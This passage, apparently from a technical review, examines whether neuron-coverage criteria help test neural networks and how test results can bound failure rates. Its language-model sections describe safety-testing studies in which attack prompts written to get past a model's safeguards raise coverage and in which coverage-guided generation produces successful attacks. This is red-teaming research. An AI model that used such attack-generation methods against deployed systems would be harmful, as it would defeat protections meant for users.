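3. Keep those that the network now gets wrong and that also raise its coverage.
4. Add them to the training data and retrain the network.
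5. Repeat with the next part and the retrained network.

Yang and colleagues then repeated the procedure, but in step 3 they kept the misclassified images that did not raise coverage. Both runs retrained on misclassified images, but only the first used images that raised coverage. If those images were more useful for retraining, the first run should have produced better networks.

It made no significant difference on any of 11 measures, including the share of adversarial examples that the networks still misclassified. The p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) ranged from 0.079 to 0.487. A small benefit could have gone undetected, so these results don't prove that the two kinds of image are equally useful. But to justify using coverage to choose retraining data, the benefit would need to be large enough to notice.

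The replication also confirmed that gradient attacks, which calculate how to change each pixel to cause a failure, find more failures than DeepHunter does. This is to be expected, because DeepHunter changes images at random and selects them for coverage. The two methods also seem to find different failures, since networks became less accurate on DeepHunter's images after retraining on examples from gradient attacks (p = 0.024).

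Yan, Tao and colleagues had attributed this to changes such as rotation and blurring, which gradient attacks can't make. Yang and colleagues tested that explanation by limiting DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels. Retraining on gradient attacks still didn't repair the failures DeepHunter found. DeepHunter may therefore be a useful addition to gradient attacks, but coverage might not be the reason, since random changes of the same kind, made without coverage guidance, could have found these failures too.

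### Geometric diversity as a rival

Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who later developed DeepGD, asked in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* whether testers could ignore the neurons of the tested network and simply choose images that differ from one another. Their preferred measure is geometric diversity. A separate network, VGG-16, describes each image by a row of numbers called features. If V is the table of these rows for a suite S, and Vᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, then:

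G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

The determinant, det, is the square of the volume that the rows span. For two images, it is the square of the area of a parallelogram. With only two features, images described by (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) have a diversity of 0.01. Any suite that contains a duplicate or has more images than features has a diversity of zero. In practice, the program removes duplicates. It also takes the logarithm, because the determinant for a large suite is too big to store.

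To check that geometric diversity reflects visible variety, the researchers started with suites of 100 images from a single class and added more classes one at a time. The score rose steadily, while a rival measure based on file compression barely changed and took about an hour to compute for one suite.

They then compared diversity and seven coverage criteria with the number of faults that random suites revealed, counting clusters of similar failures as faults. There were six combinations of network and dataset, five suite sizes from 100 to 1,000 images, and 60 suites of each size. Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with faults in all 30 cases. The coverage criteria together managed 18 out of 210:

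| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, density version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

The contrast is smaller than it looks from these counts. With 60 suites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant. On the digit networks, the clothing network and one of the CIFAR-10 networks, geometric diversity had correlations between 0.25 and 0.39, which Chen and colleagues would have called weak. Neuron coverage had a correlation of 0.24 in one of the digit experiments, which counts as a miss in the table. The correlations for diversity also vary surprisingly little, given that chance alone typically shifts a correlation by about 0.13 with so few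 suites, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

The coverage criteria had 18 successes, which is still more than the five or so expected by chance if no criterion were linked to faults. Coverage and faults may be slightly related, but too weakly to help in choosing a test suite.

The objection to DeepGD's scoring applies here too, since VGG-16 supplied the features for both the diversity measure and the clusters of failures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked this by clustering the whole test set, including images the networks classified correctly. On two networks, test suites that covered more of these clusters did not reveal more faults. This makes the objection less likely to explain the whole result, but a fault count that didn't depend on VGG-16 would be a better test.

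Geometric diversity also can't replace coverage for every purpose. The score depends only on the images, so it is the same for every network and can't measure robustness. It doesn't list what remains to be tested, either.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree largely because they count different things. Chen and colleagues studied adversarial examples and found that density-based surprise coverage worked for five of nine networks. Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied groups of failures on ordinary images and found a significant correlation in only 3 of 30 cases. Adversarial examples can produce unusual activations, so a measure of unusual activations may detect them easily. An ordinary photo of a dog that looks like a cat may produce typical activations.

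The results also depend on whether failures or faults are counted. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between diversity and the share of images that the network got wrong. They got positive results only when they counted clusters of similar failures. A varied suite may contain no more failures than a repetitive one, but fewer of its failures will be near-copies of each other.

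Results also depend on whether coverage is used to score finished suites or to guide the creation of new inputs. In the image-generation experiment by Yuan and colleagues, images kept because they raised neuron coverage caused failures more often than images altered at random. But in the DeepGD experiments, suites selected from existing images for neuron coverage did not reliably beat random suites. These findings are compatible because a generator that rewards new activations keeps altering an image so that it becomes less like familiar ones, which can cause failures, while selecting from a fixed collection leaves the images unchanged.

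Suite size remains a difficulty for newer proposals. The 2026 critique of Neural Coverage recommends using a series of growing suites, but such a series can't show that a score predicts failures, because size increases at every step.

### The case for keeping coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they say explicitly that they don't consider it useless. A tester can ignore the percentage and use the list of uncovered items. Suppose a network was trained on photographs of road signs in all weathers, and the test suite leaves one group of neurons inactive. The tester looks up the training images that activate those neurons most, sees that nearly all of them show snow, and realises that the suite contains no snow. This discovery is useful even if coverage doesn't correlate with failures across many suites.

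Aircraft software developers use code coverage in much the same way, to find code that their requirements-based tests missed. For networks, the method depends on whether a person can tell what an uncovered neuron responds to. The coverage criterion must also be neither too easy nor too hard to satisfy. If ordinary test images already activate every neuron, the list of what is uncovered is empty, and if the criterion divides each neuron's range into 1,000 sections, the list may be too long to read.

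Defenders of neuron coverage can also point out that code coverage is an imperfect predictor of bugs. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found a low to moderate correlation between coverage and a test suite's effectiveness after controlling for its size. Namin and Andrews, who studied C and C++ programs, found a correlation only in some cases. Programmers still use code coverage, so it would be unfair to reject neuron coverage just because its correlations are weak.

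However, neuron coverage is only partly comparable to code coverage. If no test runs a faulty line of code, the suite will miss what that line does wrong. But a neuron below the threshold can still affect the network's answer, so a test can expose a failure that involves the neuron without covering it.

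## Do coverage criteria work for language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. On language models, coverage criteria distinguish varied test suites from repetitive ones fairly well, but they barely separate inputs that cause errors from inputs that are merely new. RACC, a recent proposal, is meant to fix this for safety testing by counting only activations related to harmful requests.

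### Which activations to count

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. If h is the hidden state that enters a block:

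h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

After the last block, the model chooses the next token, adds it to the text and runs again. A neuron therefore has a separate activation for every token. With a prompt of 20 tokens and an answer of 100, each neuron has about 120 activations, and the tester has to decide which ones count toward coverage.

Researchers differ in which tokens they use to measure a neuron's activation. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds the threshold at any step while the model writes its answer, or, in a stricter version, at more than a set number of steps. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages each neuron's activation over all the input tokens. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the last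 token of the prompt, because each token can draw only on those before it, so only the last can draw on the whole prompt.

Whether a neuron counts as covered can depend on how the tester handles its activations across tokens. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 on three tokens, and the threshold is 0.5. The neuron is covered if one token above the threshold is enough, but not if the tester uses the average (0.4) or only the last token (0.2).

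Criteria that depend on each neuron's training range, such as multisection and boundary coverage, are also hard to apply because the tester has to run the model on its training data again to find every neuron's lowest and highest activation. This takes an enormous amount of computation, and outsiders rarely have the data. Xie and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. The tester could store just two numbers per neuron, but saving all the hidden states would be impractical. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store them for 8,000 prompts, which they put at 0.0002% of the training data. At that rate, the full data would take 2.6 million terabytes. Zhou and colleagues left these criteria out. Sign-sign coverage also takes a lot of computation because it compares tests in pairs, and 5,000 tests make about 12.5 million pairs.

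Any new text changes the activations, which is the most basic difficulty. A request for a soup recipe and a question about income tax activate different neurons, though neither tests whether the model is safe. When Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 1,500 ordinary prompts, its attention layers produced 1,500 different top-1 patterns, just as almost every photograph had produced a new one in ResNet-50.

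### Errors, noise and variety

Ren and colleagues ran the broadest study. They used six transformers from 2023 or earlier, with 12 million to 7 billion parameters (learned numbers), and reported detailed results mainly for Llama-2, BERT and T5. The six tasks were translation, summarisation and four kinds of classification: sorting news by topic, judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

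The seven criteria were neuron coverage, multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage, NLC, its variant NLC+, and causality-aware coverage. Causality-aware coverage counts the connections between neurons in adjacent layers for which the tests reveal a dependence that other neurons don't explain. The researchers used samples of the data to make the range-based criteria practical to compute.

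They asked four questions, the first of which was whether coverage responds to errors. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly and added either 5,000 adversarial versions, which changed the model's answer, or 5,000 noisy versions, which didn't. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left the answer alone, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it. If coverage reflects errors, the adversarial versions should add clearly more. For models of the Llama type, the rises in percentage points were:

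| Criterion | Noisy inputs added | Adversarial inputs added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection coverage (100 sections) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The average difference over all models and criteria is 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in the results section. In the table for the three model types, the 33 pairs of figures differ by an average of 0.23 percentage points. Whichever figure is right, nearly all the extra coverage comes from adding text of any kind.

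The large rises in boundary coverage look like an effect of sample size. Suppose each neuron's activation range is recorded on 5,000 inputs and the tester then runs 5,000 similar ones. Each neuron's highest activation is equally likely to fall in either set, so about 50% of neurons will exceed their recorded maximum by chance. With 10,000 test inputs, about 67% will. For the classification tasks, Ren and colleagues measured strong neuron activation coverage of 45% to 50% before they added the adversarial inputs and 62% to 70% afterwards.

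Causality-aware coverage is a partial exception. On the Llama type of transformer, adversarial inputs increased it about six times as much as noisy inputs did. The difference was much smaller on the other two types, but statistically significant on all three. This criterion hardly affects the average because its scores are low.

The second question was whether coverage reflects variety, so Ren and colleagues repeated Yuan and colleagues' ranking test with one suite of 5,000 different texts and two suites of altered copies. Coverage was expected to be highest for the varied suite, followed by the larger suite of copies and then the smaller one. The criteria produced this order in 26 of 33 configurations on the classification tasks, and in 44 of 55 (the paper prints 56) when translation and summarisation are included. Random guessing would produce it one time in six.

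Part of that order is almost guaranteed, since a larger suite of copies tends to cover more than a smaller one. The criteria did even better on the harder comparison, between the varied suite and the larger suite of copies. The varied suite scored higher in 30 of the 33 configurations. On Llama-2, for example, its boundary coverage was 45%, against 36% for the larger suite of copies. Two of the three exceptions came from neuron coverage on BERT with a low threshold, where every suite scored close to 100%.

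The third question was about category balance. The suites contained 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, or 5,000 split evenly between two. The scores rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. For instance, causality-aware coverage on Llama-2 rose from 0.3% to 0.4% to 1.7%. Xie and colleagues also found that coverage tended to rise with the number of categories when they drew 1,000 test questions from one, two, three or all categories of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Llama-2-7B, their version of top-k coverage rose from 19% with one category to 32% with all of them.

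If the texts already have category labels, a tester can count the categories directly and doesn't need coverage criteria. The criteria could help when there are no labels or when a suite contains many near-copies. Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, used a measure of attention-layer coverage to shrink test suites by more than 60% on average while retaining failing tests.

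### Coverage as a guide for writing tests

The last of the four questions was whether coverage helps a program generate tests that fail. The program of Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. If an altered text changed the model's answer, the program recorded it as adversarial. If it only raised coverage, the program put it back in the queue to be altered again. Each run produced 10,000 texts:

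| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random alteration) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The abstract gives the gain as 4.56%, but the introduction gives it as 3.35%. The results match the abstract, since 20.45% minus 15.89% is 4.56 percentage points. The combined criteria found 29% more adversarial texts than random alteration, while neuron coverage alone found only 15 more. The combined guidance took about 265 seconds on classification and over two hours on translation and summarisation.

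The gain may not come entirely from coverage. The guided program could alter a text repeatedly, whereas the random program seems to have altered only the original texts. Repeated alterations move a text further from its original, which might change the model's answer more often regardless of coverage. They could also change the text's meaning, in which case the new answer may be right. A fairer control would put altered texts back in the queue at random. Xie and colleagues included such a control in their own experiments and report that testing with their criteria found failures at a higher rate.

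### Safety test prompts

Zhou and colleagues had reached a more favourable verdict two years earlier, in a study of attack prompts, which are harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards. They tested four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. To 1,500 ordinary prompts they added 500 paraphrases of ordinary prompts, 500 plain harmful requests of the kind that safety-trained models refuse, or 500 attack prompts. A good criterion, in their view, should rise little for paraphrases and a lot for attacks. The average relative increases in the attention layers were:

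| Criterion | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-1 patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| Cluster-based coverage | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

They judged neuron coverage and top-k coverage the most effective. NLC had the widest gap, but its increase for attack prompts ranged from 5% on one model to 109% on another. The pattern count rose by a third because the test suite grew by a third.

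The results depended on the choice of layer and token. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, attack prompts raised neuron coverage by 15.7 percentage points more than paraphrases did in the attention layers, but by only 2.2 points more in the feed-forward layers. In the larger models, the gap narrowed as the models wrote their answers, so the last token of the prompt was the best place to measure.

Suite size can't explain the result, because neuron coverage in the attention layers still rose by an average of 10.7% when Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 of the ordinary prompts with attack prompts. But the rise may be due to the form of the attack prompts, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge often have unusual templates and instructions. Coverage also rose on the two models without safety training, which have few safeguards to get past. The study did not test harmless requests in equally unusual templates,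 which would show how much of the rise is due to dangerous content and how much to odd wording.

They also tried three applications. A small classifier that received the number of active neurons in each block distinguished attack prompts from ordinary ones with 93.6% average accuracy. This shows that activations contain useful information, but the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples, which a coverage score does not use. A simple threshold on coverage gain separated attack prompts from paraphrases with 84% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model. In a small trial on one model, generating test prompts guided by coverage produced 32 successful attacks in the fifth and final round, compared with 12 for random selection.

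### RACC: counting directions instead of neurons

In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that most neurons are unrelated to safety and that counting them all adds noise. Other researchers have also replaced neurons with more meaningful items. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses features that a second network learns from the model's activations, and *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) uses the requirements written in a prompt.

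RACC (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria) follows three design principles. Paraphrases of prompts already in the suite should add little coverage, harmless prompts should add little, and successful attack prompts should add more than other harmful prompts. Because harmless prompts add little coverage, RACC is unsuitable for checking whether a model refuses harmless requests. The third principle assumes that failing tests should raise coverage, which the critics of NLC dispute.

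The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of 100 known harmful prompts, balanced across categories of harm.
2. Run the model on them and record the hidden states in its middle layers. In Llama-2-7B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.
3. Subtract the average hidden state and apply principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which the hidden states differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Keep the first 64 and treat them as safety directions.
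4. For each test prompt, measure how far its hidden state lies along each direction.
5. Count how many directions, and combinations of directions, the test suite reaches.

If h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x, μ is the calibration average and vⱼ is the jth direction, the measurement in step 4 is:

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. In a small example, each hidden state has two numbers, the average is μ = (2, 1), and the first direction is v₁ = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with the hidden state (7, 6) differs from the average by (5, 5), so f₁ = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. This is above the default threshold of 5, so the prompt covers the first direction. Along a second direction, (−0.8, 0.6), the value is −1, so the prompt does not cover it.

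RACC has six criteria. Three apply neuron coverage, top-k coverage (with k = 2) and multisection coverage (with ten sections) to single directions instead of neurons. The other three deal with combinations. One is the share of the 2,016 possible pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together, with a lower threshold of 2.5. The remaining two use 32 clusters of calibration prompts. One counts the clusters that the test prompts reach, and the other counts the clusters that have a test prompt far from their centre.

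Wei and colleagues tested three models with 7 billion parameters on two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic. They started with a suite of harmful prompts and added equal numbers of four kinds of prompt. The table gives the average relative change for the six RACC criteria and for five neuron-level ones, including neuron coverage and NLC:

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
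|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful attack prompts | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Coverage under the neuron-level criteria rose most for harmless prompts, which the all-harmful starting suite lacked. This fits with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who started with only ordinary prompts and found that attack prompts raised coverage. In both studies, neuron-level coverage rose when the added prompts were of a kind missing from the starting suite.

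This makes it a poor filter for safety tests. In one experiment, half of the candidate prompts were paraphrases or harmless requests, and a program picked the half of the batches that added the most coverage. On SorryBench, 75% of the prompts selected using RACC's single-direction criteria were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron-level criteria and about 50% expected from random selection.

The evidence for the third principle is much weaker. Wei and colleagues varied the settings of each criterion on one model, Vicuna-7B. In their tables, attack prompts added less coverage than other harmful prompts in 29 of the 36 fixed settings, the same in three and more in four, although the paper says that attack prompts still added more. RACC is good at recognising prompts that resemble known harmful ones, but it isn't clear that it recognises attacks that succeed.

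The 64 directions also may not represent safety. The calibration set has no harmless prompts for contrast, so the analysis finds how harmful prompts differ from one another, which could be in subject, length or phrasing. Wei and colleagues inspected five directions and found a recognisable theme in each, such as violence or deception. But both of their examples for one direction begin with "Explain the concept of", so that direction may reflect phrasing. The prompt that covered the most pairs of directions was a harmless-sounding question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

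### Harm outside the calibration set

RACC's directions come from harmful prompts already collected, which risks circularity. A suite that resembles the calibration set will score well, and the tester may conclude that it covers safety in general. But a new kind of harm may lie partly along directions that RACC has discarded, and full coverage would then mean only that the suite had exercised the known kinds of harm.

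In one experiment, Wei and colleagues drew the calibration prompts from only two of the ten categories of ORBench-Toxic. They then measured coverage for three suites of 100 prompts. The first suite used the same two categories, the second used one of them and one other, and the third used two others. Average coverage was 10% lower for the second suite than for the first, and 25% lower for the third. For the three criteria that count combinations, coverage was 34% lower for the third suite than for the first.

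Wei and colleagues present this as a strength because it shows that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. But it is a concern for testers looking for unknown kinds of harm. If prompts outside the calibrated categories add less coverage, a program that selects tests by coverage will tend to choose more prompts about familiar harms instead.

RACC does pick up some unfamiliar harmful prompts, since the third suite kept about three quarters of the coverage. But some of that coverage may come from features that all texts share, and the experiment had no harmless suite for comparison. A better test would leave one category of harm out of both the calibration set and the starting suite, then add prompts from that category and an equal number of harmless prompts in separate runs. If the harmful prompts raised coverage clearly more than the harmless ones, RACC could help testers find harms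 that nobody had listed. If both raised it by similar amounts, people would still have to find new kinds of harm by other means and add them to the calibration set.

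## How can tests estimate how often a network will fail in use?

A carmaker whose testers have found 500 failures still doesn't know whether its network will fail once a day or once a year. The figures that Sun and colleagues call safety statistics can help to compare networks, but they don't measure how often a network will fail in use.

### Adversarial shares and distance curves

Sun and colleagues consider a network robust if its tests reach high coverage and a low share of them are adversarial examples. A low share is weak evidence of robustness if the tests left much of the network uncovered. Two of their digit networks had sign-sign coverage of 99.8% and 100%, with adversarial shares of 8.4% and 12.0%, so the first looks more robust. A third network had a share of only 5.8%, but its coverage was 86.7%, and the uncovered pairs might have produced more failures. The ranking also depends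 on the coverage criterion, since the first two networks swap places under value-value coverage, with shares of 7.3% and 6.7%.

A distance curve also shows how far the adversarial examples lie from the original images. The horizontal axis is the largest change to any pixel, and the vertical axis is the share of the adversarial examples found within that distance. If the curve stays low at small distances, most of the failures needed a fairly large change, which is a sign of robustness.

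The curve can mislead on its own. Suppose 1,000 tests of network A produce 10 adversarial examples, 8 of them within a distance of 0.05, and 1,000 tests of network B produce 200, 100 of them within that distance. At 0.05, A's curve is at 80% and B's is at 50%, so B looks better even though it has 100 close failures and A has 8.

None of these figures is a failure rate, because the tests don't come from the operational profile. On the photograph network VGG16, the adversarial share varied with the way the program generated the tests. It was at most 14.6% under sign-sign coverage and 22.7% when Sun and colleagues looked for inputs that pushed neurons past their training maximum, though those examples lay much further from the originals. The digit network with the 12.0% share was at least 97% accurate on ordinary validation images.

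### The failure rate as an average

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define the failure rate λ as an average over the operational profile:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies the input x and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in use. The integral adds up the failures, each weighted by how likely the input is. The pet classifier in the first section had only two kinds of photograph, so the integral reduces to the two-term sum that gave about 1.8%.

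Nobody can compute this integral for real photographs, but a tester can draw n inputs at random from the profile and count the failures. If the draws are independent, the count follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures in n tests) = C(n, k) × λᵏ × (1 − λ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n tests fail.

Independence means that one test's result doesn't change the odds for the next. Frames from the same video usually break this assumption. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, all from the same stretch of road. If the network misreads one sign, it will probably misread it in dozens of frames, and if the road has no difficult signs, every frame may pass. The tester could draw frames from many trips, or count each encounter with a sign as one test.

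### How many tests without a failure are enough?

The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − λ)ⁿ. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is λ. The tester wants n to be large enough that a network failing at this rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test:

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − λ)

When λ is small, ln(1 − λ) is close to −λ, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/λ. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact calculation gives 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 tests.

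Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the limits that the International Electrotechnical Commission sets for safety equipment that operates only occasionally. Applying the formula to those limits gives:

| Safety integrity level | Highest failure rate per use | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
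| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The 95% means that a network with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that this particular network is below the limit, which would also depend on how reliable the network was thought likely to be before testing.

One failure loosens the bound considerably. The tester now has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

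(1 − λ)ⁿ + nλ(1 − λ)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With n = 2,995, λ is about 1 in 630 instead of 1 in 1,000. A plan that allows one failure needs 4,742 tests to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

The tester has to choose the plan in advance. Suppose a team plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure, and then runs another 1,747 to reach 4,742. A network that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. If the team retrains the network to fix the failure, the test count restarts from zero because the retrained network is a different one.

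Each of the 29,956 tests also needs a correct label. Testers can reduce this number by sampling some inputs more heavily and correcting for it, and special methods extrapolate to failures too rare to observe. Some uses require failure rates far too low to confirm by direct testing. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit of one failure in 100 million driving hours for road vehicles. By the same reasoning, confirming that rate would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years for one car driving day and night.

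### Combining the profile with robustness

Zhao and colleagues try to get more information out of each label by also testing nearly identical inputs, as searches for adversarial examples do. Their method has six steps:

1. Estimate how close two inputs with different right answers can be, and divide the input space into cells smaller than that distance.
2. Estimate how likely each cell is in use. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small hill of probability on each data point and adding up the hills.
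3. Give each cell a right answer. A cell that contains labelled points takes their label. An empty cell takes the label that the network itself gives most often to random points there. A cell with conflicting labels counts as failing every time.
4. Run the network on random points in each cell and record the share it gets wrong.
5. Multiply each cell's probability by its failure share, and add up the results.
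6. Carry the uncertainty in both estimates through to the total.

Write Opᵢ for the probability of cell i and λᵢ for its failure share. The failure rate is:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Suppose three cells have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% and failure shares of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The failure rate is 0.0007 + 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0132, or 1.32%, and about three quarters of it comes from the least likely cell.

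With V for the variance of an estimate, each cell contributes this much to the variance of λ:

λᵢ² × V(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ² × V(λᵢ) + V(Opᵢ) × V(λᵢ)

If the standard deviation is 0.01 for the third cell's probability and 0.04 for its failure share, the cell contributes 0.0000082 to the variance of λ. If the other two cells are treated as certain, the standard deviation of λ is the square root of this, 0.0029. The 97.5% upper confidence bound is 1.96 standard deviations above the estimate, or about 1.9%.

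Zhao and colleagues first applied the method to points in a square, a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they used 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. They also tried two artificial sets of points and two collections of images:

| Data | Error on the test set | Average failure share, all cells equal | Estimated failure rate |
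|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| MNIST digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For the Siemens points, the estimated failure rate is higher than the plain average because the network tends to fail at the border between the classes, which runs through a part of the square where inputs are common.

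The gap between the first and last columns is harder to accept. The method assumes that the data follow the operational profile, and in that case the test error is an unbiased estimate of the same failure rate. Yet for the sparse points, the test error is nearly ten times the method's estimate. Zhao and colleagues take a low failure share within cells as a sign of a robust network. A more worrying explanation is that the third step misses failures. If the network gets an entire empty cell wrong, the method takes the network's own vote as the correct label and counts the cell as free of failures.

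The published upper bounds should also be read with care. For the Siemens points, the estimate is 0.489% and the bound is 0.490%. That bound fits the formula only if the column labelled "variance" actually holds standard deviations. If it holds variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

### What the assumptions cost for images

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so cutting each pixel's range in half would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits. Zhao and colleagues therefore used an autoencoder to compress each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 photograph to 16, and checked only the most likely cells. At the times they report per cell, checking the 170,000 MNIST cells would take about 20 hours and the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells about 43 hours. They left out the variance for both image collections, so their failure rate estimates for these collections have no upper bound.

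They suggest making a worst-case assumption about the unchecked cells. But if the checked cells make up 99% of the profile and the tester assumes the network always fails in the rest, the estimate can never fall below 1%.

The method makes six assumptions, and each costs something when the inputs are images:

| Assumption | Cost for images |
|---|---|
| Errors in the estimates are independent. | One density model supplies every cell's probability, so its errors can add up and make the bound too low. |
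| Inputs with different right answers keep a minimum distance, and the data reveal it. | If new data include a closer pair, the tester has to redraw the cells. |
| The data follow the operational profile. | Developers often collect equal numbers of each class, so the tester needs a separate collection of images from use. |
| All inputs in a cell have the same right answer. | The cells must be small, which multiplies their number. |
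| The network does better than random guessing in every cell. | Nearly all cells are empty, and the network's vote can hide its worst regions. |
| Inputs spread evenly within a cell. | Real images differ in ways such as lighting, which even pixel noise doesn't imitate. |

The third assumption is the easiest to relax, because estimating the profile doesn't require labels, so a company can use raw images from earlier products or simulations. The fifth assumption is the most damaging for safety, since it matters most in the regions where the network performs worst.

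### From a failure rate to a safety argument

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method and uses its result in an assurance case, a structured argument that a whole system is safe enough. Its main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment.

Engineers first ask, for each connection between the vehicle's parts, what would happen if a value arrived late, wrong or not at all. If the network misclassifies an object, for example, the obstacle-avoidance software can receive a wrong value, and the vehicle may then steer erratically and hit a pipeline. The engineers arrange these chains of events in a fault tree, which shows which failures must occur together to cause an accident and which can cause one alone.

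The tree lets them work backwards from a target for the vehicle to a target for the network. Suppose they allow one unsafe approach in 100,000 encounters, and one happens only if the network misreads the object and the acoustic guidance also fails. If the guidance fails in 1 encounter in 100, independently of the network, the network can misread the object in up to 1 encounter in 1,000. By the earlier calculation, 2,995 independent encounters without a misreading would support a claim that the network meets this target.

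The vehicle still has no target. Dong and colleagues propose basing one on the record of human divers and remote operators, but they say such data may not exist and urge the industry to start collecting them.

They also replaced the search through the most likely cells with a random sample of images from the data. The program tests small changes around each sampled image, then averages the failure shares with weights wᵢ for how likely each image is:

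λ ≈ (w₁λ₁ + … + wₖλₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

This does give an upper bound for images, but it seems to count common images twice. If the data already follow the profile, common images appear more often in the sample, and the weighting increases their share again. Suppose 90% of the images are of a common kind with nine times the density of the rest. The other 10% would get only 1.2% of the total weight, so a network that failed mainly on those would look much safer than it is.

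### Can any set of images represent the world?

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that in most areas no test set can support a claim about a failure rate. People collect images from search engines or take them where it is convenient, so sunny scenes and popular subjects are too common. New test sets that other researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by the original procedures produced markedly lower accuracy. To show how damaging biased collection can be, Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula from survey statistics:

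mean squared error = ρ² × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

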